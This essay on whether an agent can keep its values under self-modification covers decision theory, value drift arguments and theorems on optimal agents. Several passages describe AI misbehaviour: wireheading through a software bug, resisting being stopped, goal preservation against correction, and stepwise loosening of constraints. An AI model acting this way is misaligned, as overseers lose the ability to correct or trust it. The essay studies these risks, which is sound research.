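# Can an agent keep its values if it cannot predict how experience will change them?

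## What it means for an agent to have stable values

Value stability is the extent to which an agent keeps valuing the same things as it learns, grows or alters itself. It is a topic in decision theory, which studies how beliefs and values combine into choices, and in philosophy more broadly, since people must plan for lives that may change what they want. Artificial intelligence researchers have another reason to study it, because a program that can access its own code may be able to rewrite its goals.

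People's values change often, and mostly without a plan. A person learns to like mushrooms, switches political parties, or takes up stamp collecting and finds ten years later that it matters to her a great deal. She may welcome some of these changes, but would have tried hard to prevent others if she had foreseen them. According to one argument, an agent that cannot predict what each change will do to its values will drift incoherently from one set of values to another. Whether this is right depends on what "values", "change", "stability" and "prediction" mean, since each word has several meanings.

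### Agents, beliefs and utilities

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), an agent is anything, usually a person, that can deliberate and act. An agent has beliefs, which decision theorists usually represent as probabilities: the more confident the agent is of something, the closer the number is to 1. It also has preferences, and a utility function represents these. A utility function is a rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome or history, higher for what the agent prefers. To evaluate an act, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability that the act leads to it, and adds up the results:

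EU(act) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome, given the act) × U(outcome)

The sum is the act's expected utility, and the standard theory recommends the act for which it is highest.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. She thinks the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but carrying an umbrella is worth 5 to her, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with her hands free is worth 10. If she takes the umbrella, she gets 5 whatever the weather. If she leaves it, her expected value is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she takes it.

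Now suppose the same three outcomes are worth 4, 2 and 8 to her. She still ranks them in the same order and puts the chance of rain at 0.6, but taking the umbrella now yields 4 and leaving it yields 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she leaves it. Her values therefore include the distances between outcomes as well as their order. But if she multiplies every utility by the same positive number, or adds the same amount to each, her choices stay the same, and decision theorists treat the old and new functions as describing the same values.

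A change in her beliefs could also have led her to leave the umbrella at home. With her original utilities and a 0.4 chance of rain, leaving it has an expected utility of 6, while taking it has 5. Someone who sees only that she left it cannot tell whether she read a more favourable forecast or now minds the rain less. Anyone who infers values from behaviour has the same problem, including an agent looking back at its own.

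### Self-modification and successors

Self-modification is any change an agent makes to its own decision rule, beliefs, concepts or utility function, including building a new agent to replace itself. The resulting agent, whether altered or newly built, is its successor. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing an agent that is part of the world it acts on, groups making tools, making successors and learning over time together as ways to improve. It treats the future self as just another part of the environment, which the present agent can influence only through what it does now.

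*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes the idea. It describes an agent by its policy, a rule that maps the agent's whole history of actions and observations to its next action. In the ordinary model, an action affects only the outside world. In the paper's model, each action has two parts, (ă, π′), where ă is what the agent does to the world and π′ is the policy that will choose its next action. A second version replaces π′ with u′, the utility function that will be in force at the next step. The agent therefore picks a successor at every step, and an agent that leaves itself unchanged picks its current policy or utility function again.

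An agent can modify itself deliberately or by accident. The Gödel machine, a program designed by Jürgen Schmidhuber, may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. A Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer also changes its own policy, but by accident.

Everitt and colleagues do not count ordinary learning as a change to the agent. A learning program may respond differently to the same situation on Monday and on Friday while following a single policy, because that policy already specified what to do after every possible week. The wider definition above includes learning, since what an agent chooses to read, practise or live through alters its beliefs and concepts. That definition suits a question about experience, which seldom edits an agent's source code. Their point still matters, because whether an agent has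 changed depends partly on how much one includes in its initial policy, and experience cannot change a policy that already covers every possible history.

Many agents built on language models keep their instructions and memories as plain text, so they can modify themselves by editing that text, without changing the model's weights (the numbers learned in training). In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), coding agents could revise a written statement of their values in each round of work, while certain other rules stayed fixed. On a preliminary reading, the revised statements grew longer and more specific to the task. The agents' scores were also closer together when they could revise their values. With fixed values, the gap between the best and worst average scores was three times as wide. The scores alone don't show whether the values themselves converged or only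 their effects on the work.

Undoing an edit to an agent's description of itself may not restore the earlier agent. *Layered Mutability* (2026) reports a test of two language models with persistent memory. The experimenters changed two sentences of each agent's description of itself, let fifty items of memory build up, and then put the old description back. The agents' answers still differed from the originals about 98 per cent as much as they had under the edit, measured by the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other. The accumulated memories may have preserved the effect of the edit. The measure may also overstate the difference, since two answers can mean the same thing and share few words.

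### What experience can change

Suppose an agent has the goal of protecting a town's pets. Experience can change four parts of this agent, and the results may look alike to an observer.

Experience can change an agent's beliefs about the world. For example, an agent that wants to keep dogs safe learns that chocolate poisons them and starts to clear chocolate out of kitchens. Its behaviour is new, but only because it has found a better way to get what it already wanted.

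Experience can also change the concepts in which the agent states its goal, so that the same stated goal comes to pick out different things. This is called representation drift. *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, by Herd, Read and colleagues, offers a taxonomy of such changes and includes the example of someone who decides that the category of pets should include cows. If the town's agent made the same change, its goal would still be "protect pets", and it would give that goal the same weight, but it would now obstruct the local butcher to protect the cows.

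The values themselves may change. After years of dealing with barking dogs and angry neighbours, the agent comes to prefer a quiet town to one that is safe for animals. It still believes the same facts and means the same thing by "pet", but it values the same outcomes differently, much as a person does after learning to like mushrooms.

Finally, experience can change the mechanism that turns values into choices. Herd and colleagues call this the motivation system. It estimates how far an action would advance the agent's goals and values the action accordingly. Suppose the agent once traced the consequences of every plan, but now saves time by repeating whatever has gone well in the past. Gathering strays into one shelter has always gone well, so when an infectious disease reaches the town, the agent gathers them again, and many die. The agent still values the animals as much as ever, but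 it no longer chooses well on their behalf.

The borders between these cases are not always clear. In the cow example, if the agent's utility function assigns numbers to the phrase "pets are safe", only the meaning of "pets" has changed, not the function. If the function assigns numbers to complete histories of the town, it has changed, because histories in which the butcher stays in business have lost value. Both descriptions are correct, but the choice between them matters in practice because an agent that guards only the wording of its goal would not notice that "pets" now includes cows.

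### Three meanings of "stable"

In the strictest sense, an agent's values are stable if its utility function never changes, except for rescaling that doesn't affect its choices. An agent might have reason to want this, because it is more likely to achieve its current goals if it keeps them. The tendency to keep one's goals for this reason is called goal preservation. But strict stability also rules out any improvement. For example, an agent that protects pets but has never thought about tortoises could not come to care about them.

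In a looser sense, an agent's values are stable if they change only in ways its present values endorse. Someone who wants to be more patient and becomes so has stable values in this sense. Value drift, by contrast, is change in an agent's values over time that its earlier values did not choose or endorse. Whether a change counts as endorsed depends partly on what the agent approves. It may approve a particular result, such as caring about tortoises, or it may approve a process, such as spending time with vets and owners, without knowing what values will result. It also depends on which version of the agent must approve. If each version needs only the approval of the one just before it, a long series of approved steps can lead to values the first version would have rejected.

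Values may also count as stable if they change but stay within bounds. One could require that the pet-protecting agent never come to want an animal to suffer, whatever else it comes to care about. The agent's values might still drift within those bounds, changing in ways it never approved. It might also endorse a change that takes its values outside bounds somebody else has set.

Researchers who measure value drift in language models often ignore whether the agent would endorse the change. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) studies simulated societies in which models play characters with assigned values. It defines value drift as the shift between a character's position in its first two conversations and its position over all of them. On the stricter of two scoring schemes, 1.9 per cent of characters drifted when GPT-4o played them and 6.4 per cent when Gemma-4-E4B did. The figures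 are useful for comparing models, but the measure doesn't distinguish characters that changed their minds for reasons they would have accepted at the outset from those that changed without such reasons.

### Coherence at one moment and consistency over time

An agent's values can be inconsistent at a single moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes Alex, who prefers computer A to B, B to C, and C to A. He owns a C and has $100. He pays a dollar to swap the C for a B, another to swap the B for an A, and a third to swap the A for a C, which leaves him with the computer he started with and $97. His preferences were cyclic from the start and did not change during the trades. No utility function can represent cyclic preferences.

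Other agents have preferences that contain no cycles at any given time, yet they still defeat their own plans. A person who wants to save for retirement may prefer saving while the next contribution is some way off, but prefer a small treat once she has the money, because of how she discounts the future. Suppose she divides the value of any reward by one plus the number of days she must wait for it, and she can have either 50 in ten days or 80 in twelve. Today the smaller reward is worth 50/11, or about 4.5, to her and the larger is worth 80/13, or about 6.2, so she plans to wait for the larger one. Ten days later, the smaller is worth 50 and the larger 80/3, or about 27, so she takes the smaller.

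This is dynamic inconsistency, in which an agent's later self will not carry out the plan its earlier self judged best. It can occur even when the agent's values stay the same in one sense, since the saver applied the same discounting rule throughout. A change of values also need not produce it, since someone can come to like mushrooms without breaking any plan. An agent can therefore be coherent both today and tomorrow, yet have no assurance today about what it will do tomorrow.

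### How much an agent can predict about itself

Self-prediction is an agent's forecast of its own later behaviour or values. The most demanding kind is a forecast of what the agent will do in every situation it meets. An agent with such a forecast could test a proposed change to itself by checking every decision the change would lead to.

An agent might instead predict its later values without predicting its choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory gives the example of Ulysses, who would most like to hear the sirens without being tied up and then sail home. He knows that their song will make him want to stay on their island for good, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. Ulysses would have only two options once he heard the song, so he can predict what he would do from what he would want. With more options, or harder ones, knowing what an agent will want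 is no longer enough to predict what it will do. A chess player can be quite sure that her opponent wants to win and have no idea of his next move. It is also possible to predict a choice without knowing the values behind it, as when we predict that the walker will leave her umbrella at home but don't know what she will then value.

The least demanding kind of self-prediction is knowing that some property of one's future self will hold. The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov, could not foresee its moves. But they knew how it searched through possible games, so they had what *Vingean reflection* calls a "well-justified but abstract belief" that it was trying to win. An agent could hold a similar belief about its successor. In *New report* (2015), a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares set out to make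 an agent's reasoning about its future versions reliable even if those versions are far more intelligent than it is. A less intelligent agent could hardly work out every choice of a more intelligent one in advance, so any confidence it has must rest on a more general property. This might be that the successor will pursue the same goal, or only that it will never take certain actions.

An agent might want its values never to change, to change only in ways it would endorse, or to stay within bounds. Experience might change its beliefs, its concepts, its values or the mechanisms that act on those values. The question in each case is whether the agent must predict its later choices or values, or whether it only needs to know that some property will hold.

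## The argument that unpredictable experience makes values drift

The argument that an agent's values will drift if it cannot predict how experience will change them has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The agent acts on its values.
2. Its experiences, including its changes to itself, alter those values.
3. To keep its values, it must choose its experiences and modifications by their effect on them.
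4. It cannot predict that effect.
5. So its values wander incoherently from one set to another.

This argument is reconstructed from the work of several authors, each of whom defends only part of it. The first premise is Jilk's claim, in *Conceptual-Linguistic Superintelligence* (2017), that a highly intelligent machine's purposes will enter into most or all of its decisions.

The premise that experience alters values has more supporters. LessWrong's *Value Drift*, a reference entry on a forum about reasoning and AI, mentions people whose beliefs evolve with life experience and AI systems that come to interpret their goals differently as they learn. Neither example has to involve a change in values, since the first is about beliefs and the second is about representation drift. An answer to the forum question *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* makes the stronger claim that a learning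 system has a spread of possible goals, which depends on the situation and evolves as the system encounters new situations. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle about as wide a range of tasks as people can.)

The claim that keeping one's values requires prediction has an everyday counterpart. People who know that they procrastinate or lose their tempers have a responsibility to manage themselves, and *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) argues that this often requires them to predict when they will choose badly. Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015) considers a machine that learns its values from what it observes, and can choose what to ask or observe based on how the answer would affect those values. For example, an agent that protects a town's pets and wants to go on caring about dogs might interview dog owners and avoid the neighbours. But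 Armstrong assumes that a highly intelligent machine could predict these inputs, which conflicts with the fourth premise.

### Jilk's choice between improvement and certainty

Jilk comes closest to making the whole argument. He imagines an intelligence explosion in which each AI system builds a more intelligent successor or turns itself into one. Each system has reason to preserve its purposes, and a successor with different ones might even destroy the system that built it. But software changes in discrete versions, and Jilk argues that a system could not always prove that a new version keeps the old purposes. He bases this on Rice's theorem, which limits what any program can decide about programs in general.

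In his view, putting the purposes in a protected part of the code would not solve the problem. A utility function depends on other parts of the system to measure the world and act on it, so an upgrade to those parts can change the function's effects without changing the function itself. The result would be representation drift, as when the pet-protecting agent came to count cows as pets.

The system must therefore either give up improving itself or accept some risk to its purposes. If it accepts the risk, it has to decide how much change to tolerate and which purposes matter most. Jilk argues that the system's purposes cannot settle this, because any guidance they gave would already be part of the purposes at risk. The system would have to think beyond them and question its own values. It might even oppose some of its basic drives to pursue longer-term goals, as people do. *LLM AGI may reason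 about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, an essay about systems built on language models, also expects an AGI to reason about its own goals unless somebody prevents it. The essay allows that careful countermeasures could delay this.

Jilk's claim that the purposes give no guidance is doubtful. A utility function that ranks every possible future also ranks the futures in which a successor wants something else. Suppose the pet-protecting agent expects to keep 900 animals safe if it stays as it is, 1,200 if it upgrades and keeps its goal, and 300 if it upgrades and loses its goal. If p is the chance of losing the goal, upgrading saves 1,200 − 900p animals on average, which is more than 900 whenever p is below one third. The agent judges all three futures by the utility function it has now, a method called current-utility evaluation. It has to estimate the risk and the damage,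 but it doesn't have to predict what its new values would be. Jilk's claim is more plausible if the agent's purposes are loose concepts, as he thinks they may be, and don't assign a number to every future.

His conclusion is also weaker than the fifth step of the argument. He says that nothing can guarantee that the original purposes survive, but they could still survive forever. He never says that values drift incoherently, and he finds some comfort in the thought that systems able to reflect on an intelligence explosion would scrutinize it as it continued.

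### Predicting what one has yet to learn

An agent that learns continually has a harder task than checking one new version of itself. Suppose an AI rewrites its own code based on what it observes, and wants to know whether it will stick to its present course. Using its present code, it would first have to predict what code it will learn from inputs it has not yet received. If it already knew those inputs, it would have no reason to learn from them. It would then have to predict how the new code will respond to still later inputs, using some shortcut because it cannot run through every case. It would also have to predict what those responses will do in the world. Finally, it would have to account for feedback, because its actions affect what it observes next, and those observations change the code again. If the pet-protecting agent opens a shelter for sick strays, it will observe many of them,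 and what it learns will shape its next version.

An agent may be able to predict some of its later values even if, as the argument suggests, it cannot completely forecast its experience. A student starting a medical degree cannot know what she will learn in her third year, but she can be fairly confident that she will want her patients to recover. The fourth premise holds only if no shortcut lets the agent predict even this much about its later values, and the difficulty of predicting inputs does not show that no such shortcut exists.

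Small accidents might make even a rough forecast unreliable. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, notes that some people say a thought that changed their lives did not feel inevitable. If something had stopped them from thinking it on Tuesday, it might not have come on Thursday, or might not have had the same effect. By analogy, a small twist in the thinking of an AI that is starting to modify itself could decide which of its many preferences prevails. The analogy makes this plausible, but it doesn't show how often such twists would matter or whether an agent with strong, settled values would be as easy to divert.

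Alex Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) suggests that an agent could learn to predict its own drift. Turner imagines an AI that is rewarded during training for approaching diamonds. Further training could make it care less about diamonds. But the AI also learns to predict what it will observe, which depends on what it will do. Someone who wants pretzels only when a bag of them is near will wrongly expect to walk past the bag unless she knows this about herself. The same pressure to predict accurately pushes the AI to learn which situations bring out which of its values and, roughly, how training will alter them. It can then reject plans that it expects to weaken its interest in diamonds. It might also set up tripwires that restore an earlier copy of itself if its values shift too far. Turner offers this as a plausible story with invented details, and lists open questions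 about whether it would work. It still weakens the claim that an agent cannot predict how experience will change it, because the learning that puts its values at risk could also improve its forecasts.

### Small changes that make room for larger ones

An agent may predict the next change correctly and still fail to see where a series of changes will lead. The essay *Schelling Shifts During AI Self-Modification* describes an AI that can work faster if it loosens one of its own constraints. The AI is sure that it would still obey the constraint perfectly at 95 per cent of the original strength, so it stops there. The next version faces the same choice and loosens the constraint by 5 per cent again. The constraint is now at 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25 per cent of its original strength, which is less than the first version was willing to accept. At this rate it falls below half after 14 changes.

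The essay explains the slide by arguing that weakening the constraint makes the next version more willing to weaken it again, and that the first version fails to foresee this. But the constraint would keep weakening even if later versions were no more willing to weaken it, because each version allows the same 5 per cent cut from its own starting point. If every version measured its cuts from the original strength, the slide would stop at 95 per cent, and the first version would only have to predict that its successors would keep the rule. They might not, since a version that cares less about the constraint may also care less about a rule that protects it.

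The harm may also appear long after the change that caused it. In one of the essay's examples, an early version of an AI becomes slightly less reluctant to cause people discomfort. This has no visible effect for a great many versions, until a far more intelligent one, looking for ways to improve an already excellent world, decides that people would be better off if they were less comfortable. In another example, an AI trying to model human well-being gives slightly more weight to brain chemistry and slightly less to purpose and meaning. Later versions continue the trend, and their behaviour looks fine until one of them is able to give the whole human race a drug that induces pleasure. In both cases, behavioural tests of the earlier versions would have found nothing wrong. The essay admits that the examples may be a little ridiculous. They show how drift could stay hidden, but give no evidence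 of how likely that is.

One reader replied that almost any AI would want to avoid value drift, so people don't need to solve the problem in advance, except perhaps for a system that starts far below human intelligence and improves itself. The author answered that even an AI as intelligent as a person might wrongly judge a small change to be safe. Both may be right, since an agent that wants to keep its values has a reason to be careful, but care does not help much if the agent cannot recognize the dangerous changes.

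### Losing values from one successor to the next

Some values may be easier to pass on than others. *Value drift threat models*, an essay about the ways an AI's values might change, begins with an AI that has a thousand "shards" of desire, learned influences on its decisions that are active only in some situations. One of them is a concern for human beings. The AI builds a successor with a somewhat different set of shards, and that successor builds another. Intelligence, power and skill at making tools help an agent whatever else it wants, so the environment keeps rewarding the desires for them. Concern for human beings isn't rewarded in this way, and each successor has a slightly different idea of what it involves. After many successors, the only desires left are those that every version has passed on.

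An AI designing its successor could also leave out some of its values by accident. The essay compares it to a person writing moral philosophy, who may care a good deal about fun in everyday life but forget to mention it. The shards active during design work may differ from those that guide the agent the rest of the time. If a few shards also have far more influence than the others, which the essay describes as likely, the successor may inherit only a small part of what its designer valued. Some values may also depend on a particular way of thinking, so an upgrade to the agent's intelligence could remove them without anyone deciding to.

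A reader commenting on the essay goes further and argues that a rapid and lasting change of environment is enough to make an agent's values drift, even if the agent never builds a successor or modifies itself. An agent in unfamiliar surroundings has to extend its values to cases they never covered, and something other than its present values may determine how it does so. For example, a person who has always kept promises to neighbours may stop thinking of the people next door as neighbours after moving to a large city. The reader adds that AI systems would be at risk until they were intelligent enough to anticipate the problem, and so treats prediction as the solution.

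If values drifted because of selection among many agents, prediction would not help. Suppose equal numbers of two kinds of agent begin work. One kind cares only about pets and never copies itself, while the other also wants to multiply and doubles its numbers every year. After ten years there are 1,024 agents of the second kind for every one of the first. No agent has changed its values, and each may have predicted its own behaviour perfectly, yet the population has gone from an even split to almost entirely the second kind. The same can happen along a line of successors if agents that put survival first are the ones that survive to build others. An argument for drift that relies on selection therefore doesn't need the premise that agents cannot predict their own values.

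### How quickly small risks add up

All these accounts suggest that an agent that keeps changing must lose its original values sooner or later. Whether this is so depends on how the risk behaves. Suppose that each change carries a 1 per cent chance of destroying the original values, that the risks are independent, and that nothing can bring lost values back. The chance that the values survive 100 changes is

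0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

or about 37 per cent. The odds are even after 69 changes, and after 500 the chance of survival is below 1 per cent. If the risk never falls, the chance of survival tends to zero, however small the risk is.

Now suppose that the risk shrinks. Count the changes from k = 2 and let the risk at the k-th be 1/k², so that the risks are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The chance of surviving every change up to the n-th is

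(1 − 1/2²) × (1 − 1/3²) × … × (1 − 1/n²) = (n + 1)/(2n)

Each factor equals (k − 1)(k + 1)/k², so most of the terms cancel in the product. For the first three changes the product is 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16, or 5/8. Up to k = 100 it is 50.5 per cent, and it approaches one half as k grows. An agent could therefore keep changing for ever and still have a 50 per cent chance of never losing its values, although its first change was 25 times as risky as each change in the earlier example.

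However, the risk has to fall quickly enough. If it is 1/k instead of 1/k², the chance of surviving through the n-th change is 1/n, which is 1 per cent at n = 100 and approaches zero as n grows. In general, if no single change is certain to destroy the values, they have some chance of surviving for ever only if the risks have a finite sum.

An agent might reduce the total risk by changing itself in smaller steps. Jilk notes that if designers suddenly add many units to a neural network, its behaviour changes unpredictably, because nobody knows the right starting strengths for the new connections. The effects are easier to predict if they add a few units at a time and let each batch settle. If the risk grows with the square of the size of a change, an agent that splits one change with a 1 per cent risk into ten equal parts faces a risk of 0.01 per cent at each step, or about 0.1 per cent in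 total. But if the risk is proportional to the size, splitting the change gains nothing. Jilk also warns that small improvements to software leave awkward workarounds, which build up until the developers prefer to make a large change by redesigning the system. The risk may even grow, since Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) show that self-modification can make the performance of imperfect agents deteriorate exponentially.

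The risks may not be independent either. In the essay on Schelling shifts, loosening a constraint once makes the agent more likely to loosen it again, so the chance that its values survive falls faster than it would if the risks were independent. Risks with a common cause can have the opposite effect. If 1 per cent of agents have a hidden flaw that would ruin their values at any change, and the rest have no flaw, then 99 per cent keep their values no matter how many changes they go through.

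It also matters whether lost values can be restored. Suppose each change has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the original values if the agent still has them, and a 9 per cent chance of restoring them if it does not. In the long run, the agent has its original values 90 per cent of the time, because at that level the losses (1 per cent of 90) balance the recoveries (9 per cent of 10). An agent that has lost its values may not want to recover them, in which case other people, or something the agent arranged beforehand, such as Turner's tripwires, would have to restore them. Either would need a way to detect the loss, but not a way to predict which experience would cause it.

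### The premises that are open to attack

One can object that experience changes only an agent's beliefs, not its values. *Value learners and wireheading*, an essay on agents that learn what to value, describes a way to turn a changing utility function into a fixed one. The agent looks ahead to a future date and values outcomes according to the utility functions it might have by then. An agent whose rule is "protect whatever the townspeople turn out to love" can then learn that they love tortoises without any change in what it values. But the method causes a problem if the agent always looks a fixed number of steps ahead. Suppose it looks ahead to Friday on Monday, and to Saturday on Tuesday. On Monday, it would prefer to keep using Friday the next day, so it has a reason to rewrite the rule to prevent what it sees as value drift, even though the change follows a fixed rule.

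*We don't know our own values but reward bridges the is-ought* argues that the human brain treats "our values" as something to find out about, much as it might work out where the dog is in an apartment. On this view, someone who tries stamp collecting and comes to love it may have discovered a value she already had, rather than acquired a new one. One reader found this as strange as the idea in Plato's dialogues that to learn is to recollect something forgotten. It is hard to tell from the collector's behaviour which view is right, since she would collect stamps either way. The views disagree about whether there was already a fact about what she valued before she tried it.

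Another objection is that an agent may not need to predict its values to keep them. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* notes a tension between predicting one's conduct and deciding what to do. A person deliberating about whether to keep a promise seems to need only to work out what the right choice would be. If she treats her choice as an event to forecast, she may stop treating it as hers to make. The paper does not conclude that she should ignore her weaknesses, since managing them responsibly often takes prediction. But its view is compatible with an agent that maintains some of its values by continuing to decide in accordance with them, and forecasts its conduct only when it expects to fail.

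Finally, drift need not be incoherent. A reader of the essay on Schelling shifts suggested that a value might drift because it conflicted with the agent's other values, in which case the original value was arguably the mistake. *Value drift threat models* notes that people now regard the change in attitudes to slavery as moral progress, and that an AI might describe its own drift in the same way. *Contra "Strong Coherence"*, an essay whose author calls it low-confidence speculation, questions whether intelligent systems have a single fixed utility function. It describes values as context-dependent influences on decisions. On that view, an agent that acts differently in a new setting may have the same values as before. Even if its values do change, whether the agent is incoherent depends on how its earlier and later choices fit together.

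## Theorems about agents that optimise perfectly

An agent that always takes the best action according to a single utility function can judge a change to itself as it would any other action. Several researchers have proved that an ideal agent of this kind keeps its values. No real agent meets all the conditions of their proofs, but the conditions help show what a real agent would need to keep its values.

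### The argument for goal preservation

The argument comes from Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which describes tendencies he expects in advanced AI systems of any design unless somebody counteracts them. In the transcript of his March 2008 conference talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he points out that a change to a system's own software affects everything it does afterwards. A faster algorithm keeps helping forever, but a small change to the system's goals could keep doing harm forever, judged by its current goals. His example is an agent that loves books until a mutation, or a suggestion from a malicious arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them. An agent that foresees this has a reason to protect its utility function.

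Omohundro also expects such a system to study itself in detail before it changes anything, and to state its goals explicitly. Its designers may have left the goals implicit in a complicated algorithm. Later versions will modify themselves too, and their changes can serve the present goals only if those goals are clear.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its present final goals, the ones it pursues for their own sake, because it is more likely to act for them in the future if it still has them. The argument doesn't cover subgoals, which an agent will change whenever it finds a better route to its final goals. Bostrom thinks that keeping final goals is in a sense more fundamental than survival, because a program that can copy itself and switch bodies may not need to preserve any particular body, as long as something with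 the same goals carries on.

Both authors allow exceptions. An agent may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent that acts out of compassion. It may also delete part of its utility function if that part takes a lot of resources to store and will probably never matter. Omohundro adds the case of a utility function that rewards the agent for the time during which its stored utility function has the value zero. The best way to satisfy that function is to overwrite it. People also sometimes choose to change their values. Someone may decide to have a child while predicting that she will come to value the child for its own sake, even if she doesn't much like children now. Perhaps she wants to be a person who cares about someone in that way.

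The argument gives an agent a reason to keep its goals, but that reason is little help if the agent can't tell which changes would alter them. Omohundro's remedy is careful self-study, which works only if it can reveal which changes those are.

### Hibbard's proposition

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, turned the argument into a proposition about an agent that chooses its successor at every step. After a history h of actions and observations, the agent's policy π picks an action a and the policy π′ that will choose next. The value of the policy is

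v(π, h) = u(h) + γ × v(π′, ha)

where u(h) is the utility of the history so far, ha is that history followed by the action, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later utility count for less. The value after an action is an average over the observations that might follow, weighted by their probabilities. The optimal policy, π*, always picks the action and successor with the highest value.

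Hibbard proves that π* always picks itself as its successor. Suppose it picked a different policy, π′, because π′ was strictly better. Then π′ would have to do better than π* after some observation. But π* would, by definition, choose the best available action and successor at that point too, so π′ could not do better.

The proof has three conditions. The first is that γ stays constant, which rules out the kind of discounting that made the saver abandon her plan. The second is that the environment cannot read or alter the agent's program. The third is that the agent changes its policy only if the new one is strictly better. Hibbard thinks this is reasonable because an agent has no reason to make the effort of modifying itself for no gain. Without the third condition, the proof shows only that keeping its policy is one of the agent's best choices, and a modification might be equally good by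 the agent's calculation.

### Choosing a successor by name

Everitt and colleagues wanted to show that every optimal agent is safe, not just that a safe one exists. With each action in their model, the agent does something to the world and chooses its policy or utility function for the next step.

The agent chooses its next policy by name, because its options cannot include every policy. A policy specifies a response to every history, and a history includes the names the agent chose earlier. With n names and two possible actions in the world, there are at least 2^n ways of responding to the latest name, so some policies have no name. Everitt and colleagues prove that one can always add a name for an optimal policy. Computer programs are a natural choice of names, with an interpreter that turns each program into a policy.

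A history in this model has the form

ă1 π2 e1 ă2 π3 e2 …

where ă1 is the agent's first action in the world, π2 is the policy it chooses for the second step, and e1 is what it then observes. It has to choose π2 before it sees e1. A utility function assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every finite history, and the agent's total utility is the sum of these numbers over time, with each step weighted by a further factor of γ.

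The utility functions depend only on observations and on actions in the world, so the agent loses no utility merely by modifying itself. A designer could penalize every modification, but that would also discourage useful ones, such as a change that makes the agent's calculations faster. The agent's beliefs about what it will observe next also depend on its past actions in the world and not on its modifications to itself.

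### Three ways to value the future

To value an action, the agent needs a utility function with which to judge the future and an assumption about which policy will choose its later actions. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent, which value an action at step t as follows:

hedonistic: E_ig[ sum of γ^(k−t) × u_{k+1}(h_k) ]

ignorant: E_ig[ sum of γ^(k−t) × u_t(h_k) ]

realistic: E_re[ sum of γ^(k−t) × u_t(h_k) ]

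Here h_k is the history up to step k, u_t is the utility function in force at step t, and each sum runs from k = t onwards. E_ig is the expected value if the present policy keeps choosing every action, whatever modifications the agent makes. E_re is the expected value if each new policy takes over from the previous one. The hedonistic agent judges each later moment by the utility function it will have by then. The ignorant and realistic agents both use their present utility function, but only the realistic agent takes into account how modifications will affect its behaviour.

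The paper illustrates the difference with an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. Its utility function equals its reward, which is between 0 and 1 at each step. Then it finds a bug that lets it type a command to replace this function with one that always equals 1. Suppose that γ is 0.9, that good play earns 0.8 per step, and that the agent can send the command along with a good move. After the change, it values all moves equally, and its careless play earns 0.3 per step.

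A constant amount c at every step has a total value of c/(1 − 0.9), or 10c, so all three agents assign a value of 8 to keeping their goal. The hedonistic agent assigns 10 to the change, because it expects to rate every moment at 1, so it sends the command. The ignorant agent assigns 8 to the change, because it assumes that it will keep playing well under its present policy, so it is indifferent to sending the command. The realistic agent expects 0.8 from the first move and 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from the careless play that follows, for a total of 3.5, so it does not change its utility function.

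Everitt and colleagues prove that the hedonistic and ignorant agents have the same weaknesses in general. No policy has a higher hedonistic value than one that always sets the utility function to 1. In the worst case, such an agent then cares only about surviving to enjoy its maximum utility, and could be hard to stop. The ignorant agent gives an action the same value whichever self-modification comes with it, so it may damage itself by accident.

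The result for hedonistic agents still holds if they correctly predict what their successors will do. An agent can therefore perfectly foresee a change in its values and still welcome it. Self-prediction protects an agent's values only if the agent judges what it foresees by its current values.

### The theorem and its two conditions

The main theorem is about the realistic agent, which meets two conditions: it anticipates the consequences of self-modification, and it uses current-utility evaluation. Let π1 be its first policy, and suppose that π1 is optimal by the realistic value function. Then, whatever the agent observes, and whatever policy π_t it has adopted by step t,

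Q(h, π_t(h)) = Q(h, π1(h))

where Q(h, a) is the realistic value of taking action a after history h, judged by the original utility function u1. In other words, the action chosen by the latest policy is always as good, by the agent's original values, as the one its first policy would have chosen.

The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the present policy acts optimally by u1, and one possible successor would make a mistake after a certain observation. The agent gives every observation a probability above zero, so the mistake lowers the successor's expected value. If the observation has a probability of 0.01 and the mistake would reduce the value by 0.5, the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0045. Even this small loss is enough for the agent to reject the successor, because π1 is available and doesn't make the mistake. The policy it does choose must therefore act optimally too, and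 the same reasoning applies at the next step.

The agent may still modify itself. It could adopt a faster program that behaves the same way, or a policy that would act badly only in situations the agent will never reach. But no change it makes will lead to choices that are worse according to u1, even if it breaks ties at random.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that an agent that might find a way to modify itself must be able to predict the consequences. Their theorem shows that an agent will keep its values if it predicts those consequences and judges them by its current utility function. It does not show that every agent needs to do both, so it does not establish that an agent can keep its values only by choosing changes according to their effects. They also note that Hibbard's proposition holds for ignorant agents. An ignorant agent sees no difference in value between keeping its policy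 and replacing it, so if it changes only for a strict improvement, it will keep its policy and its values without predicting anything about its successors.

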